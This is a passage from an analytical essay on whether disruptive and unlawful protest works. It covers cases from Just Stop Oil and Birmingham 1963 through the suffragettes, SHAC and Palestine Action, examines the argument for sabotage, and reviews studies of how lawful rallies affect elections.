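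By contrast, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, another experiment with a control group, found that extreme tactics reduced support for climate policies and did not help a moderate group. The tactics it tested included damaging infrastructure, which may explain some of the disagreement. Together, these studies suggest that nonviolent roadblocks have small effects on opinion in either direction.

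### Prison sentences and new laws

The drawbacks of the M25 blockade are easier to establish than its benefits. In YouGov polls during 2023, well over half of Britons disapproved of Just Stop Oil. Some of its members went to prison for years.

In July 2024 a judge at Southwark Crown Court sentenced five people for conspiring to cause a public nuisance by planning the blockade. Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the group, got five years and the others got four each. Prosecutors said the protests delayed more than 700,000 vehicles by a total of over 50,000 hours. That is an average of about four minutes per vehicle, though some people missed funerals or medical appointments.

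In March 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled that these sentences were excessive. It cut Hallam's to four years, two of the others to three years and the remaining two to 30 months, reducing the total from 21 years to 15. The court also considered the sentences of eleven other environmental protesters and left ten unchanged.

Parliament had meanwhile tightened the law. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 put public nuisance into statute, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Ministers had introduced it in 2021, before Just Stop Oil existed, so the group did not cause it. The Public Order Act 2023 followed a wave of roadblocks by Just Stop Oil and similar groups. It made it an offence to lock oneself to things or to interfere with major transport and energy sites, and it let courts ban individuals from protests. In 2025 the government went further and banned Palestine Action, a group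 that damages property, under terrorism law.

In 2023, ministers also made regulations that let police restrict marches causing "more than minor" disruption. The High Court ruled the regulations unlawful in 2024, and the government lost its appeal in May 2025. While in force, they applied to all marchers, including people who had never supported a roadblock. A moderate group can therefore gain a little public support because of radical groups but lose some of its own freedom to protest.

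Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its street protests, and held a last march in London the following month. It claimed victory because the Labour government elected in 2024 had promised to issue no new oil and gas licences. But Friends of the Earth and other lawful campaigners had been lobbying and suing over fossil fuel projects for years, so the promise is no better evidence that roadblocks work than that lobbying or lawsuits do.

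## When repression wins sympathy for lawbreakers

British courts kept some of Just Stop Oil's organisers from protesting on the roads for years. In Montgomery in 1956, by contrast, mass indictments put the boycott on front pages and made its supporters more determined. Protesters who break the law give the police a reason to act, so their success depends heavily on whether the response is more likely to stop them or to bring them publicity and strengthen their supporters' resolve.

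### From jiu-jitsu to backfire

In March 1930, Mohandas Gandhi and his followers began walking about two hundred miles to the sea, where they made salt in defiance of a British monopoly. In May, volunteers walked up to a salt works at Dharasana, and police beat them to the ground with steel-covered sticks. Nobody fought back, and more volunteers kept coming. They never got into the salt works, but an American reporter, Webb Miller, described the beatings for readers in Britain and the United States, and support for Indian independence grew.

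Richard Gregg, an American who had gone to India to study Gandhi's methods, called this *moral jiu-jitsu* in a 1934 book. A jiu-jitsu fighter uses an opponent's momentum against him, and Gregg thought that people who refused to hit back would throw their attackers off balance morally. Dharasana is poor evidence for that. Thomas Weber, a scholar of Gandhi, found that the police there showed no scruples about beating the volunteers, and that some hit harder because the volunteers wouldn't resist.

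In 1973 the political theorist Gene Sharp proposed *political jiu-jitsu*, in which repression wins protesters support from bystanders who had taken no side, the government's own supporters, and the community the protesters come from, even if the attackers themselves feel nothing. Two days after troops shot peaceful marchers in St Petersburg in January 1905, the tsar's finance minister reported that the killings had hurt Russia's credit abroad.

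Sharp had less to say about the many beatings and massacres that don't help the victims' cause. The social scientist Brian Martin tried to explain them with his *backfire model*, in which force backfires when people whose reaction can hurt the authorities learn of it from a credible source and think it unjust or disproportionate. But when the Indonesian army and its allies killed hundreds of thousands of people, mainly communists, in 1965 and 1966, the American and Australian governments were pleased to see the communists eliminated.

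Martin lists five ways in which authorities try to limit outrage. Most of his examples come from the 1991 shootings in Dili, East Timor:

- *Cover-up.* Indonesia cut electronic communications out of East Timor. The filmmaker Max Stahl hid his tapes in the cemetery, went back for them and gave them to a friend to take abroad.
- *Devaluing the target.* The commander of Indonesia's armed forces called the marchers "scum".
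- *Reinterpretation.* The government first put the number of dead at 19, while an independent inquiry counted 271. At Dharasana, the British claimed that injured volunteers were faking.
- *Official channels.* Indonesia held inquiries and gave a few people short prison sentences, but tried no senior commander. Inquiries take time, and many people assume that they will deliver justice.
- *Intimidation and rewards.* Troops searched Dili for independence supporters and beat or killed them, while officers had careers to gain by repeating the official account.

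All five failed to contain the outrage over Dili, mainly because Western journalists had seen the shooting. Earlier massacres by Indonesian troops in East Timor, with no foreign cameras present, had drawn little attention abroad.

The model explains individual cases persuasively but is hard to test against them. If a massacre causes no outrage, one can always say the cover-up worked, and a successful cover-up leaves few records to check.

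### Birmingham in 1963

Birmingham, Alabama, is the best-known American example of backfire, although the campaign began with a different plan. Fred Shuttlesworth, a Baptist minister who had led protests in the city since 1956, invited King's SCLC to join him. King needed a success because his campaign in Albany, Georgia, had failed to end segregation there.

The organisers called their plan "Project C", for confrontation. According to the Bill of Rights Institute's *The March on Birmingham*, the plan was meant to press merchants to desegregate and hire fairly. This was the strategy Luders describes of raising disruption costs. Sit-ins at downtown lunch counters began on 3 April 1963, and for a while they achieved little. The police commissioner, Eugene "Bull" Connor, had the demonstrators arrested politely. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Birmingham Campaign of 1963*, the national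 press found nothing to report, most black residents stayed out of the campaign, and established black leaders worked against it.

Then police used dogs to clear a crowd of black bystanders, and journalists recorded a German shepherd attacking a nonviolent protester. After that, King and his lieutenant Wyatt Tee Walker began planning for news coverage. The city had refused permits for marches and obtained a court injunction against further demonstrations. King disobeyed the injunction on Good Friday, 12 April, and wrote his "Letter from Birmingham Jail" in his cell. The arrests used up the campaign's money, and by the end of April it was running out of adults willing to go to jail.

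The organisers turned to schoolchildren. On 2 May more than 1,000 students tried to march downtown and police arrested hundreds of them, according to Mesa Arts Center's *Birmingham Campaign 1963*. At first Connor took them away in school buses. When the jails were full, he used fire hoses and dogs, and pictures of this appeared on television and front pages.

President Kennedy sent Burke Marshall, the Justice Department's head of civil rights, to arrange talks. Marshall nearly persuaded King to call off the protests without real concessions, but Shuttlesworth held out for more. The agreement of 10 May was still modest. Bhamwiki's *Birmingham Truce* lists the agreement's first step as desegregating the stores' fitting rooms within three days. The larger gain was the bill Kennedy proposed, which Congress passed as the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Birmingham desegregated fully only after the Act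 passed.

Historians disagree about whether the organisers meant to provoke Connor from the start. The Encyclopedia of Alabama rejects the idea, partly because filling the jails had already failed in Albany and the Kennedy administration had shown no sign of helping. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Birmingham campaign 1963* describes King as seeking arrests to overfill the jails. Both could be right, since the organisers could have sought arrests without trying to provoke violence. A month of arrests had made little news, so the violent response seems to have mattered much more than the arrests.

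It is also uncertain how much of the result was due to sympathy. As firemen turned on the hoses, black spectators threw bricks and bottles at the police and nearly started a riot. The Encyclopedia of Alabama credits the demonstrations and riots that followed the agreement in other cities, along with international pressure, with moving a reluctant Kennedy. He may have acted partly because he feared disorder. Still, public concern about civil rights had risen sharply by the middle of 1963, and Wasow found that newspapers kept to the language of rights when police attacked peaceful marchers. Peaceful protest met with force probably produced much of the result, even if not all of it.

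Local business leaders had their own reasons to settle. Black and white negotiators met in the office of Sidney Smyer, a white businessman. Alabama News Center (2023) reports that he had been at a Rotary convention in Tokyo when Japanese newspapers printed a picture of Freedom Riders being beaten in Birmingham. The riders were challenging segregation on interstate buses.

### Evidence from other countries

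Dramatic cases like Birmingham can't show how often repression backfires. Stephan and Chenoweth's finding that nonviolent campaigns did better than violent ones under violent crackdowns can't show this either, because both kinds of campaign faced force. To show that force helped the nonviolent campaigns, researchers would need to compare them with similar campaigns that the authorities left alone.

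Sutton, Butcher and Svensson (2014), in *Explaining political jiu-jitsu*, asked instead which attacks backfire. They combined global records of governments' extreme violence against unarmed protests between 1989 and 2011 with the NAVCO data on campaigns. Unlike earlier statistical work, theirs treated reactions at home and abroad as separate outcomes. Violence was more likely to lead to larger protests and defections from the security forces where a campaign organisation already existed, but organisation made no difference to the reaction abroad. Within established campaigns, violence was more likely to lead to both larger protests and international repercussions if the campaign had its own media, whether traditional or online.

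This fits Martin's emphasis on exposure and counts against Piven and Cloward's suspicion of formal organisations. The causal claim is weaker, because movements with newspapers and members are probably also more popular to begin with, and that popularity may be why they grow after a massacre.

Sutton and colleagues also identify a selection effect in the NAVCO dataset. In an invented example, soldiers fire on 100 protests. Sixty collapse at once and never become campaigns large enough to be included. The other 40 belong to established campaigns, and 20 of those grow. A researcher who looks only at the campaigns will find that shooting backfires half the time, when the true figure across all 100 protests is one in five.

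Researchers have also studied why repression leads people to join protests. People might learn something new from police violence about the government or the protesters' chances, or it might simply make them angry. Aytaç, Schiumerini and Stokes (2018), in *Why Do People Join Backlash Protests?*, tested these explanations against each other in Turkey. In May 2013 police had used tear gas to clear a small sit-in at Gezi Park in Istanbul, and within days people were protesting in most of the country. Their experiment suggested that emotion links repression to protest. The park survived, but the larger protests didn't bring down the government, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the prime minister, won the presidency the following year.

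### When repression works

Albany's police chief, Laurie Pritchett, had studied King's methods before the campaign there in 1961 and 1962. His officers arrested hundreds of demonstrators without beating them in public, and he sent many of them to jails in nearby counties so that his own never filled up. King left without a settlement. Connor used much the same approach for most of April 1963, and the Birmingham campaign might well have failed if he had kept to it, because a strategy that depends on outrage needs the opponent to make mistakes.

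Brutal repression can also succeed. In June 1989, Chinese troops killed at least hundreds of people in Beijing while foreign journalists reported from the city. The killings caused intense outrage abroad, and several governments imposed sanctions. But the Communist Party kept the army's support and didn't need the approval of foreign viewers. China has seen no protest movement on that scale since.

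Onken and colleagues cite Chenoweth and Stephan's finding that nonviolent campaigns succeed as often against more repressive governments as against less repressive ones. That is a fair reply to the claim that ruthless governments always win, but it is less reassuring because it leaves out the protests those governments ended before they could become campaigns.

### Who looks violent

Backfire also depends on viewers agreeing that the protesters were peaceful. Manekin and Mitts (2022), in *Effective for Whom?*, tested this by showing people simulated news articles in which protesters marched, marched and blocked traffic, or destroyed property (police cars in the American version, garbage cans in the Israeli one). The articles also varied the protesters' ethnic group. There were 2,269 participants in the United States and 3,063 in Israel, and they rated how much the protest required police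 action on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | United States | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| March by white protesters | 3.84 | 4.68 |
| Blocking traffic | +0.43 | +0.39 |
| Destroying property | +2.97 | +2.15 |
| Black protesters | +0.27 | |
| Arab protesters | | +0.96 |
| Ethiopian Jewish protesters | | +0.18 (not significant) |

In both countries, destroying property raised demand for police action far more than blocking traffic did. "Police action" could mean directing cars as well as using batons, so this isn't quite a measure of support for force. But it suggests that protesters who destroy property make it much easier for the authorities to justify their response.

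The ethnic effect varies widely in size. In the United States, destroying police cars had about eleven times the effect of the protesters' race. In Israel, participants saw a greater need for police at a peaceful Arab march than at a roadblock by white Jews. Participants also rated all three minorities as more violent than the majority. These differences were clearest for peaceful protest and mostly disappeared once the protesters destroyed property. White and Jewish participants showed this bias, but black and Arab participants did not.

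Readers in the first experiment may have been guessing at the protesters' cause. In June 2020, during the George Floyd protests, Manekin and Mitts ran a second experiment that described white and black Americans marching for the same goals. Black marchers seemed more violent when they protested against racism and police brutality than when they protested against layoffs, but the cause had no significant effect on views of white marchers. An explicit commitment to nonviolence clearly helped white marchers. Its effect for black marchers was in the same direction but not statistically significant, which is weak evidence that the effect differs between the groups.

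Manekin and Mitts link this bias to results in the NAVCO data for 1946 to 2006. About half of nonviolent campaigns by majority groups succeeded, compared with about one in five by ethnic minorities. Prejudice among onlookers is one possible reason. Another is that minorities more often demand autonomy or an end to occupation, which governments are reluctant to concede, although minorities also did worse among campaigns with the same type of goal. Dollbaum, Dollbaum and Borbáth (2023), in *A Comment on Manekin & Mitts 2022*, reanalysed the experiments and the campaign data. They confirmed the direction of the effects, but some changes to the analysis altered their size and statistical significance.

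None of this makes violence the better choice for minorities, as Manekin and Mitts themselves say. In *Resistance is Not Futile*, Bivens and Thurber (2026) used new data that track how the ethnic make-up of campaigns changes over time. They found that campaigns made up only of excluded groups succeeded less often than those made up only of privileged groups, but that minorities still did better with nonviolent methods than with violent ones.

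Birmingham shows that the bias can be overcome. The marchers were black and most of the national audience was white, but the pictures still moved people. It probably helped that many of the marchers were children, whom even a hostile newspaper would struggle to present as a threat.

### What breaking the law adds

Unless police are willing to make unlawful arrests, they can't arrest protesters until a law is broken, so organisers who plan to break one can choose roughly when and where a confrontation will happen. Gandhi's walk to the sea was legal, which left the British with no good option for 24 days. Arresting him early would have looked like punishing people for walking, but the march gained support each day they waited. Much of the publicity came from this lawful part, but people followed it because they knew Gandhi planned to break the salt law at the end.

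In Birmingham the authorities made much of the protest illegal by refusing permits and obtaining the injunction. The US Supreme Court later ruled twice on the Good Friday march, with different results. In 1967 it upheld the contempt convictions of King and other leaders, holding that they should have challenged the injunction in court before disobeying it. In 1969 it threw out Shuttlesworth's conviction for marching without a permit, because the permit law gave officials too much discretion. If the organisers had obeyed every order in force, they would have stopped marching around 10 April, three weeks before the children set out.

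Repression can backfire even when its targets haven't broken the law. The marchers in Dili were in a funeral procession, and the Birmingham police dogs first made news when police used them to clear bystanders. A government also has a harder time justifying an attack on lawful protesters, because it can't say it was enforcing the law.

Which law protesters break also matters. Making a little salt on a beach harms nobody, so beating someone for it looks grotesque. A roadblock delays people who have nothing to do with the dispute, and officers who carry the protesters away without hurting them may seem to be just doing their job.

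## Sabotage and property destruction campaigns

Sabotage costs its targets money. This gives saboteurs leverage that marchers lack, but it also gives the authorities a much better reason to act against saboteurs.

The evidence on whether sabotage works is weaker than the evidence on sit-ins or riots. Long sabotage campaigns are rare, so nobody can compare hundreds of them as Biggs and Andrews compared southern cities. Saboteurs work in secret, and police never solve many of their crimes. Companies have reason to deny that attacks made them close a site, since admitting it invites more attacks, while activists tend to claim credit for any closure. Most of these campaigns also ran alongside lawful groups with similar aims, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a given result.

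Research on terrorism doesn't settle whether sabotage campaigns succeed. *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, a 2006 article by the political scientist Max Abrahms, examines 28 groups that the US government had listed as terrorist. They had achieved only 7 per cent of their 42 policy aims, and groups that mostly attacked civilians did worse than groups that mostly attacked military targets. This comparison is between kinds of human victim, so it doesn't cover campaigns that mainly attack buildings and machines, even when some of their members also hurt people.

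### The suffragettes, 1912–1914

Emmeline Pankhurst's Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU) used marches, heckling and window-breaking before its members turned to arson and bombing. They attacked empty houses, churches, railway stations and the post until war broke out in August 1914. Postal workers were among the injured.

C. J. Bearman's *An Examination of Suffragette Violence* (2005) treats the attacks as an organised attempt to coerce the government by alarming the public, and concludes that they failed and set the cause back. Historians more sympathetic to the WSPU, such as June Purvis, reply that militancy made votes for women impossible to ignore and that ministers did not want it to start again after the war.

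The votes in Parliament give Bearman some support. In May 1911 the House of Commons backed a limited women's suffrage bill by 255 votes to 88. In March 1912, weeks after suffragettes had broken windows across central London, a similar bill lost by 222 to 208. But Irish Nationalists had turned against the bill because they feared it would endanger Home Rule, and a coal strike kept some Labour supporters away. Most of the arson came after this vote, so it can't explain the defeat, though it may have contributed to the larger defeat of another bill in May 1913.

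The argument about ministers' fears is harder to test. Parliament gave the vote to most women over 30 in 1918, more than three years after the WSPU stopped its attacks. By then Asquith, who had resisted the reform as prime minister, had left office, a coalition was in power, and the government had to rewrite the electoral law anyway so that soldiers could vote. Fear of renewed arson may have helped, but the other causes would probably have been enough.

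Luders's reasoning suggests why burning houses was a weak form of pressure. Unlike a shopkeeper facing a sit-in, the owner of a burned house could not grant what the protesters wanted, and the fires did little harm to ministers.

The campaign's effect on lawful suffragists was mixed. The National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies rejected violence, but hostile crowds mistook its members for militants and attacked some of them on a march to London in 1913. Yet the National Union grew to more than 50,000 members by 1914. Some people may have joined because it seemed reasonable compared with the WSPU, though a new alliance with the Labour Party had also strengthened it. The government barred the WSPU from holding meetings in London's parks and prosecuted the printer of its newspaper, which worried editors who had no sympathy for arson.

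### The Animal and Earth Liberation Fronts

Small, unconnected groups have used the names Animal Liberation Front (ALF) and Earth Liberation Front (ELF) to claim responsibility for attacks on laboratories, farms, logging companies and housing developments. The FBI counted more than 1,200 crimes by animal rights and environmental extremists in the United States between 1990 and mid-2004.

Some of the targets closed permanently, but a small business with one building is easier to close than a large one with insurance. A horse slaughterhouse in Redmond, Oregon, did not reopen after a fire in 1997. But after a 1998 fire caused about $12 million of damage at the ski resort in Vail, Colorado, the company rebuilt and opened the expansion that the arsonists had wanted to stop. The University of Washington also rebuilt a plant research centre that the ELF burned in 2001.

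It is hard to trace any national policy to these fires, and there is little polling on how they affected support for animal rights or conservation. The legal consequences are much clearer. In January 2006 federal prosecutors announced charges against 11 people over attacks in five western states. The following year an Oregon judge sentenced ten defendants who had pleaded guilty. Their terms ranged from about three to thirteen years, and the judge applied a terrorism provision to several of the sentences.

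Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act in November 2006. It extended a 1992 law, which covered attacks on businesses that use animals, to people and companies connected with those businesses. It also covers threats that put someone in reasonable fear of serious injury. The Act exempts lawful protest and boycotts, but in 2009 prosecutors used it against four Californians over demonstrations at researchers' homes. A judge dismissed the charges in 2010 because the indictment was too vague about what the four had done.

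Five other activists sued, saying that fear of the Act had kept them from lawful protest. In *Blum v. Holder* (2014), a federal appeals court dismissed their case, finding their fear of prosecution too speculative. The ruling is weak evidence of how many people the Act deterred, since people can fear a law they have misjudged.

The FBI's own conduct gave lawful groups better reason for concern. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed investigations of several advocacy groups, including Greenpeace and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals. He found that the bureau had opened some of them on weak grounds and classified some cases of nonviolent civil disobedience as terrorism.

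### Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty

Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) was the campaign with the best-documented effect on its target. British activists founded it in 1999 to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested products on animals. SHAC concentrated on the company's banks, insurers, investors and suppliers. Its supporters held lawful demonstrations, but some also made threats and damaged property, and in 2001 attackers beat the company's managing director.

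In January 2001 the Royal Bank of Scotland refused to renew Huntingdon's loan of more than £20 million. An American investment bank rescued the company but later withdrew too. Huntingdon also lost its insurance broker and its auditor, and in 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed its parent company's listing on the morning the shares were due to start trading.

Luders's two costs fit these decisions well. Huntingdon could not stop testing on animals without closing, but to a bank, Huntingdon was one customer among thousands. A bank lost little by dropping it and avoided protests at branches and directors' homes. The results can't show how much the lawbreaking added, though, because those firms faced lawful and unlawful pressure at the same time.

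Huntingdon survived because the British government replaced some of the services that private firms had withdrawn. The Bank of England gave it an account, and the trade department arranged its insurance. Animal testing policy did not move in SHAC's direction. The number of scientific procedures on animals in Britain rose from about 2.7 million in 2000 to about 3.7 million in 2010, largely because laboratories bred more genetically modified mice.

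Rune Ellefsen traced the legal response in *Judicial Opportunities and the Death of SHAC* (2016). Companies obtained injunctions that kept protesters away from their premises, Parliament created new offences, and police arrested most of the campaign's leaders in 2007. Courts then convicted them of conspiracy to blackmail, and in 2009 a judge gave seven organisers sentences of four to eleven years. In the United States, six activists went to prison under the 1992 law for helping to run the American campaign. SHAC closed in 2014.

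Some of these measures could also apply to people who had made no threats. The Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 made it a crime to commit certain civil wrongs, such as trespass, to harm an animal research organisation by disrupting its contracts. A protester against a different kind of company would usually have faced only a civil claim for the same conduct.

In *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign* (2020), Ellefsen and Joel Busher asked why the campaign never turned to killing. They found that activists had moral objections to it and thought it would damage their cause. Because activists already limited their own violence, it is difficult to say how much the harsh policing prevented.

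### Palestine Action

Palestine Action began in 2020, aiming to close the British operations of Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms company. It also attacked firms that it believed were helping Elbit, including banks. The group's lawyers counted 385 actions in five years, according to The Times of Israel's *8 Palestine Action activists convicted over attack on UK defense company* (2026). Raids on a Thales factory in Glasgow and on Elbit companies in Kent and Bristol each caused more than £1 million of damage. In Bristol, one activist fractured a police officer's spine.

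The best-known sign of success is an Elbit site at Aztec West, a business park near Bristol, which a *Guardian* reporter found deserted in September 2025 (reprinted in The Irish Times as *Israeli arms manufacturer closes UK facility targeted by Palestine Action*, 2025). Somerset Council, which Palestine Action had also targeted, had sold the property the year before. Elbit's lease ran until 2029, according to Arab News' *Israel’s biggest arms producer closes UK factory targeted by Palestine Action* (2025).

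In ynet's *Britain*, Elbit sources said instead that work there had stopped more than a year earlier for commercial reasons. Both accounts could be partly true, because the cost of guarding a building is a commercial reason to leave it. The unexpired lease suggests that Elbit left earlier than planned, but doesn't show why.

It is also hard to credit the group with changing government policy. Britain suspended about 30 of its 350 arms export licences for Israel in September 2024, but ministers did so after a legal review, while other campaigners were challenging the exports in court.

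On 20 June 2025 activists damaged two military aircraft at RAF Brize Norton. Yvette Cooper, the home secretary, confirmed the same day that she would ban Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation. She had accepted officials' recommendation to do so in May, according to the Court of Appeal's *Ammori v SSHD* (2026). British law counts serious property damage as terrorism if it has a political purpose and is meant to influence the government or intimidate the public, but officials told Cooper they knew of no earlier ban based on property damage.

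The ban on Palestine Action took effect on 5 July 2025. Belonging to the group or inviting support for it carries up to 14 years in prison. People began holding signs declaring their support. In the year to June 2026, 3,630 of Britain's 3,867 terrorism-related arrests (94 per cent) were for supporting the group, according to figures compiled by the civil liberties group Liberty and reported in Arab News' *Palestine Action ban drives surge in UK terror-related arrests*. Defend Our Juries, which organises the sign-holding protests, put the total at about 4,200 by early November. More than 700 people had been charged by June, but none had been convicted, because the courts had put their cases on hold, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K.'s ban on Palestine Action under terror legislation was lawful* (2026).

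Cooper's advisers had predicted that the penalties would "deter rather than embolden individuals". They were badly wrong about peaceful supporters. The ban may still have deterred sabotage, its main purpose, but the arrest figures can't show whether it did. The figures also don't measure public support, since a few thousand people could be willing to risk prison even if most of the public was hostile.

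Huda Ammori, one of the group's founders, challenged the ban. In February 2026 the High Court ruled it unlawful in *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. The judges agreed that the group promoted its cause through crime, but found that only a very small number of its actions amounted to terrorism and that ordinary criminal law could deal with the rest. In June the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling. It gave more weight to the risk of future attacks and to the home secretary's judgement, but accepted that her decision "may have been borderline".

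The Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal in November 2026 and reserved its judgment, as The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action refuses to apologise for sledgehammer attack against policewoman* reports. On 3 December, while the ruling was pending and the ban was in force, a jury convicted eight activists over the raid in Kent.

The Court of Appeal rejected Ammori's comparison with the suffragettes, reasoning that the suffragettes had operated openly while Palestine Action used secret cells. The suffragettes who chained themselves to railings did act openly, but the suffragette arsonists of 1913 worked at night and tried to get away. The court argued more convincingly that Palestine Action did not practise civil disobedience, since its members worked in secret and tried to avoid punishment.

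Ammori also pointed to an animal rights campaign that had caused about £1 million of damage without being banned. The court replied that nobody had assessed that group as terrorist and that its activities had ended in 2014, a description that fits SHAC. The comparison is still useful because police told Cooper that ordinary charges against individuals did not capture the organisation behind them, yet conspiracy charges had put SHAC's leaders in prison. Imprisoning them took almost ten years, however, and they were easier to identify than members of secret cells.

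### How repression reaches lawful groups

The Court of Appeal accepted that the ban on Palestine Action would discourage some people from lawful protest. It gave little weight to those arrested for holding signs, because they knew or ought to have known that they were supporting a banned group. It was more concerned about people who want to criticise Israel or support Palestinians, which remains legal, but fear that police will take this as support for Palestine Action. The court thought their number was "likely to be significant". The High Court had called the overall interference with free speech and assembly "very significant".

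This harm is easy to underestimate because arrest records don't include people who stay at home. It probably falls most heavily on cautious people, such as those who could lose a job or a visa if police stopped them by mistake.

Repression can also spread to lawful groups through the wording of a law. In 2017, after the protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline, Oklahoma passed a law that raised penalties for trespass and damage at pipelines and other infrastructure. Under it, an organisation that conspires with an offender can be fined ten times as much as the individual. More than a dozen states have since passed similar laws. A group that trains people for lawful marches might reasonably worry about what its trainees do later.

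Sabotage is only part of the reason legislators pass harsher protest laws. Most of the Dakota Access protesters damaged nothing, and Britain also tightened its protest laws after Just Stop Oil's nonviolent roadblocks. Legislators also choose how broadly to write a law, and can punish arson severely without restricting boycotts or marches. Such laws don't necessarily stop lawful groups from winning, either. Animal welfare organisations had campaigned for decades against testing cosmetics on animals, and in 2013 the European Union completed its ban on selling cosmetics tested that way.

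### Malm's argument for property destruction

Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology, makes the best-known recent strategic case for sabotage in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021). Malm notes that decades of lawful and nonviolent climate protest have not stopped companies from building new fossil fuel projects. Each new pipeline or power station leads to decades of emissions, because its owners keep it running to recover their investment. He therefore thinks activists should damage such property to make investors see new projects as too risky, and continue until governments ban them.

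He accepts that destroying property is a form of violence but thinks it far less serious than hurting people, which he rejects. He argues that admired movements won with help from militants, citing the suffragettes and Haines's work on radical flanks. He thinks the ELF achieved little because it acted without a mass movement.

Malm's historical evidence is weaker than he suggests. Historians still disagree about whether the suffragettes' militancy helped their cause, and Haines studied donations to groups whose rivals were known more for sit-ins and militant speeches than for sabotage. Malm's explanation of the Earth Liberation Front's failure is plausible but hard to test, because few campaigns have combined sabotage with a mass movement in a rich democracy.

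The argument about investors is more promising, and SHAC offers it some support. Suppose a pipeline costs $1 billion and earns $100 million a year, a return of 10 per cent. If investors expect a 5 per cent chance each year of an attack that costs $200 million, the expected loss is $10 million a year and the return falls to 9 per cent. Some investors would go elsewhere. But if the government insures the pipeline, the return goes back to 10 per cent and taxpayers bear the risk. Britain did much the same for Huntingdon, and governments have stronger reasons to protect their energy supply than to protect one testing company.

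Critics have mostly attacked Malm for neglecting the consequences of sabotage. James Wilt, writing in *Canadian Dimension* in 2021, objects that Malm says too little about the repression that would follow and who would suffer it. Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* expected a political backlash, especially if sabotage raised energy prices. Malm can reply that climate change will also do enormous harm and that lawful protest has had a long time to stop it. That would justify larger risks, but only if sabotage reduced emissions.

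The sabotage of the Dakota Access pipeline is a discouraging example. Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, whom Malm admires, damaged the pipeline repeatedly in 2016 and 2017 and then confessed in public. Oil began flowing commercially in June 2017. A judge applied a terrorism provision, sentenced Reznicek to eight years in prison, and ordered her to pay about $3.2 million. Montoya got six years.

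## What lawful marches, rallies and petitions achieve

Activists who give up roadblocks and sabotage can still march, rally and petition. The results of these methods are the baseline for judging illegal protest, because a sit-in that wins a new law adds nothing if a permitted march would have won it too. Some of the best evidence comes from researchers who used differences in weather to estimate the effects of rallies, and a few found surprisingly large effects on elections.

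### The Tea Party and the rain

The Tea Party was a conservative movement that opposed the Obama administration's spending and taxes. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its lawful rallies in 542 counties. *Do political protests matter*, by the economist Andreas Madestam and three co-authors, compared counties where it rained that day with those that stayed dry.

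Rain comes close to random assignment here. The tax deadline fixed the date, so organisers couldn't wait for better weather. The economists also controlled for each county's usual chance of rain in April. The wet and dry counties had voted similarly in 2008, before the rallies.

Rain cut attendance roughly in half. The step from protesters to votes is easiest to follow in a county of 100,000 people:

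1. Rain kept about 82 protesters at home.
2. In the 2010 election for the House of Representatives, the county cast about 1,040 fewer Republican votes than a similar dry county.
3. If the missing protesters explain the whole difference, each protester was worth 1,040 ÷ 82, or about 13 Republican votes.

The economists' more exact estimate is 12.6, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 4 to 21. The number of Democratic votes hardly changed, so the rallies seem mainly to have brought out extra Republican voters.

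Thirteen votes per protester is probably too high. Attendance figures came from three sources that often disagreed, and the main estimate uses their average. If the highest figures are right, rain kept 170 people at home instead of 82, and each protester added about six votes. The paper's national estimate of 3.2 to 5.8 million extra Republican votes works out at about seven per protester, although it supposedly uses the same estimate of 12.6 votes each. Rain may also have affected votes in other ways, as Mellon argues of weather studies in general. A wet rally is less inspiring for those who attend, and local newspapers ran fewer stories about the movement where it rained.

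Madestam and colleagues also repeated the analysis with rain from 627 April days in earlier years, which can't have affected the rallies. About 9 per cent of those days produced an apparent effect on the Republican vote at least as large as the real one. When they combined all their outcomes, the figure was 2.9 per cent. This is fairly good evidence that the rallies had an effect, but weaker evidence about how many votes they affected.

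The rallies seem to have worked by starting local groups. Dry counties had about 13 per cent more Tea Party organisers in 2010 and much larger rallies that April. Their representatives also cast about one more conservative vote among the 24 that a conservative lobby group scored in 2010. Democratic incumbents in dry districts were an estimated 9 percentage points more likely to retire, but that estimate looks too high because fewer than 5 per cent of them retired in all.

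In March 2010, despite one extra conservative vote per member, Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance reform that the movement bitterly opposed. The movement's larger success came that November, when Republicans won control of the House.

### The Women's March and the school strikes

About three million people joined the Women's March on 21 January 2017, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration. The march was lawful, and nearly all local events passed without arrests. Larreboure and González (2021), in *The Impact of the Women’s March on the U.S. House Election*, tried to use rainfall to estimate the march's effect, as the Tea Party study had, but found that rain did not predict how many people marched. This is a reason for caution about other studies of the march that rely on rainfall, such as Pinckney (2019), *Did the Women’s March Work?*.

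Larreboure and González then used an algorithm to select the best predictor of march size from 50 measures of the weather. The best predictor was unusual warmth, which was associated with *smaller* marches. They suggest that people found other things to do outdoors on a mild January day.

By this method, an extra 1,000 marchers in an average county raised turnout in the 2018 House election by 1.5 percentage points and the vote share of women and ethnic minority candidates by about 13 points. Most of the gain in vote share went to white women from both parties, and the Democratic Party as a whole gained nothing.

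The 13 points deserve little weight, because the researchers had to search for a weather measure that worked and because a county's vote share for women depends heavily on whether any woman is on the ballot. The economist Moresi found no evidence that the March changed women's chances of being elected. Larreboure and González found that larger marches in 2017 led to larger ones in 2018, which is easier to believe and matches what happened after the Tea Party rallies.

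Fridays for Future is harder to classify as lawful or unlawful. In 2019 German pupils skipped class, mostly on Fridays, to demand action on climate change. The marches were generally lawful, but German states require children to attend school and can fine families for truancy. Many pupils therefore broke the law by attending marches that adults could attend legally.

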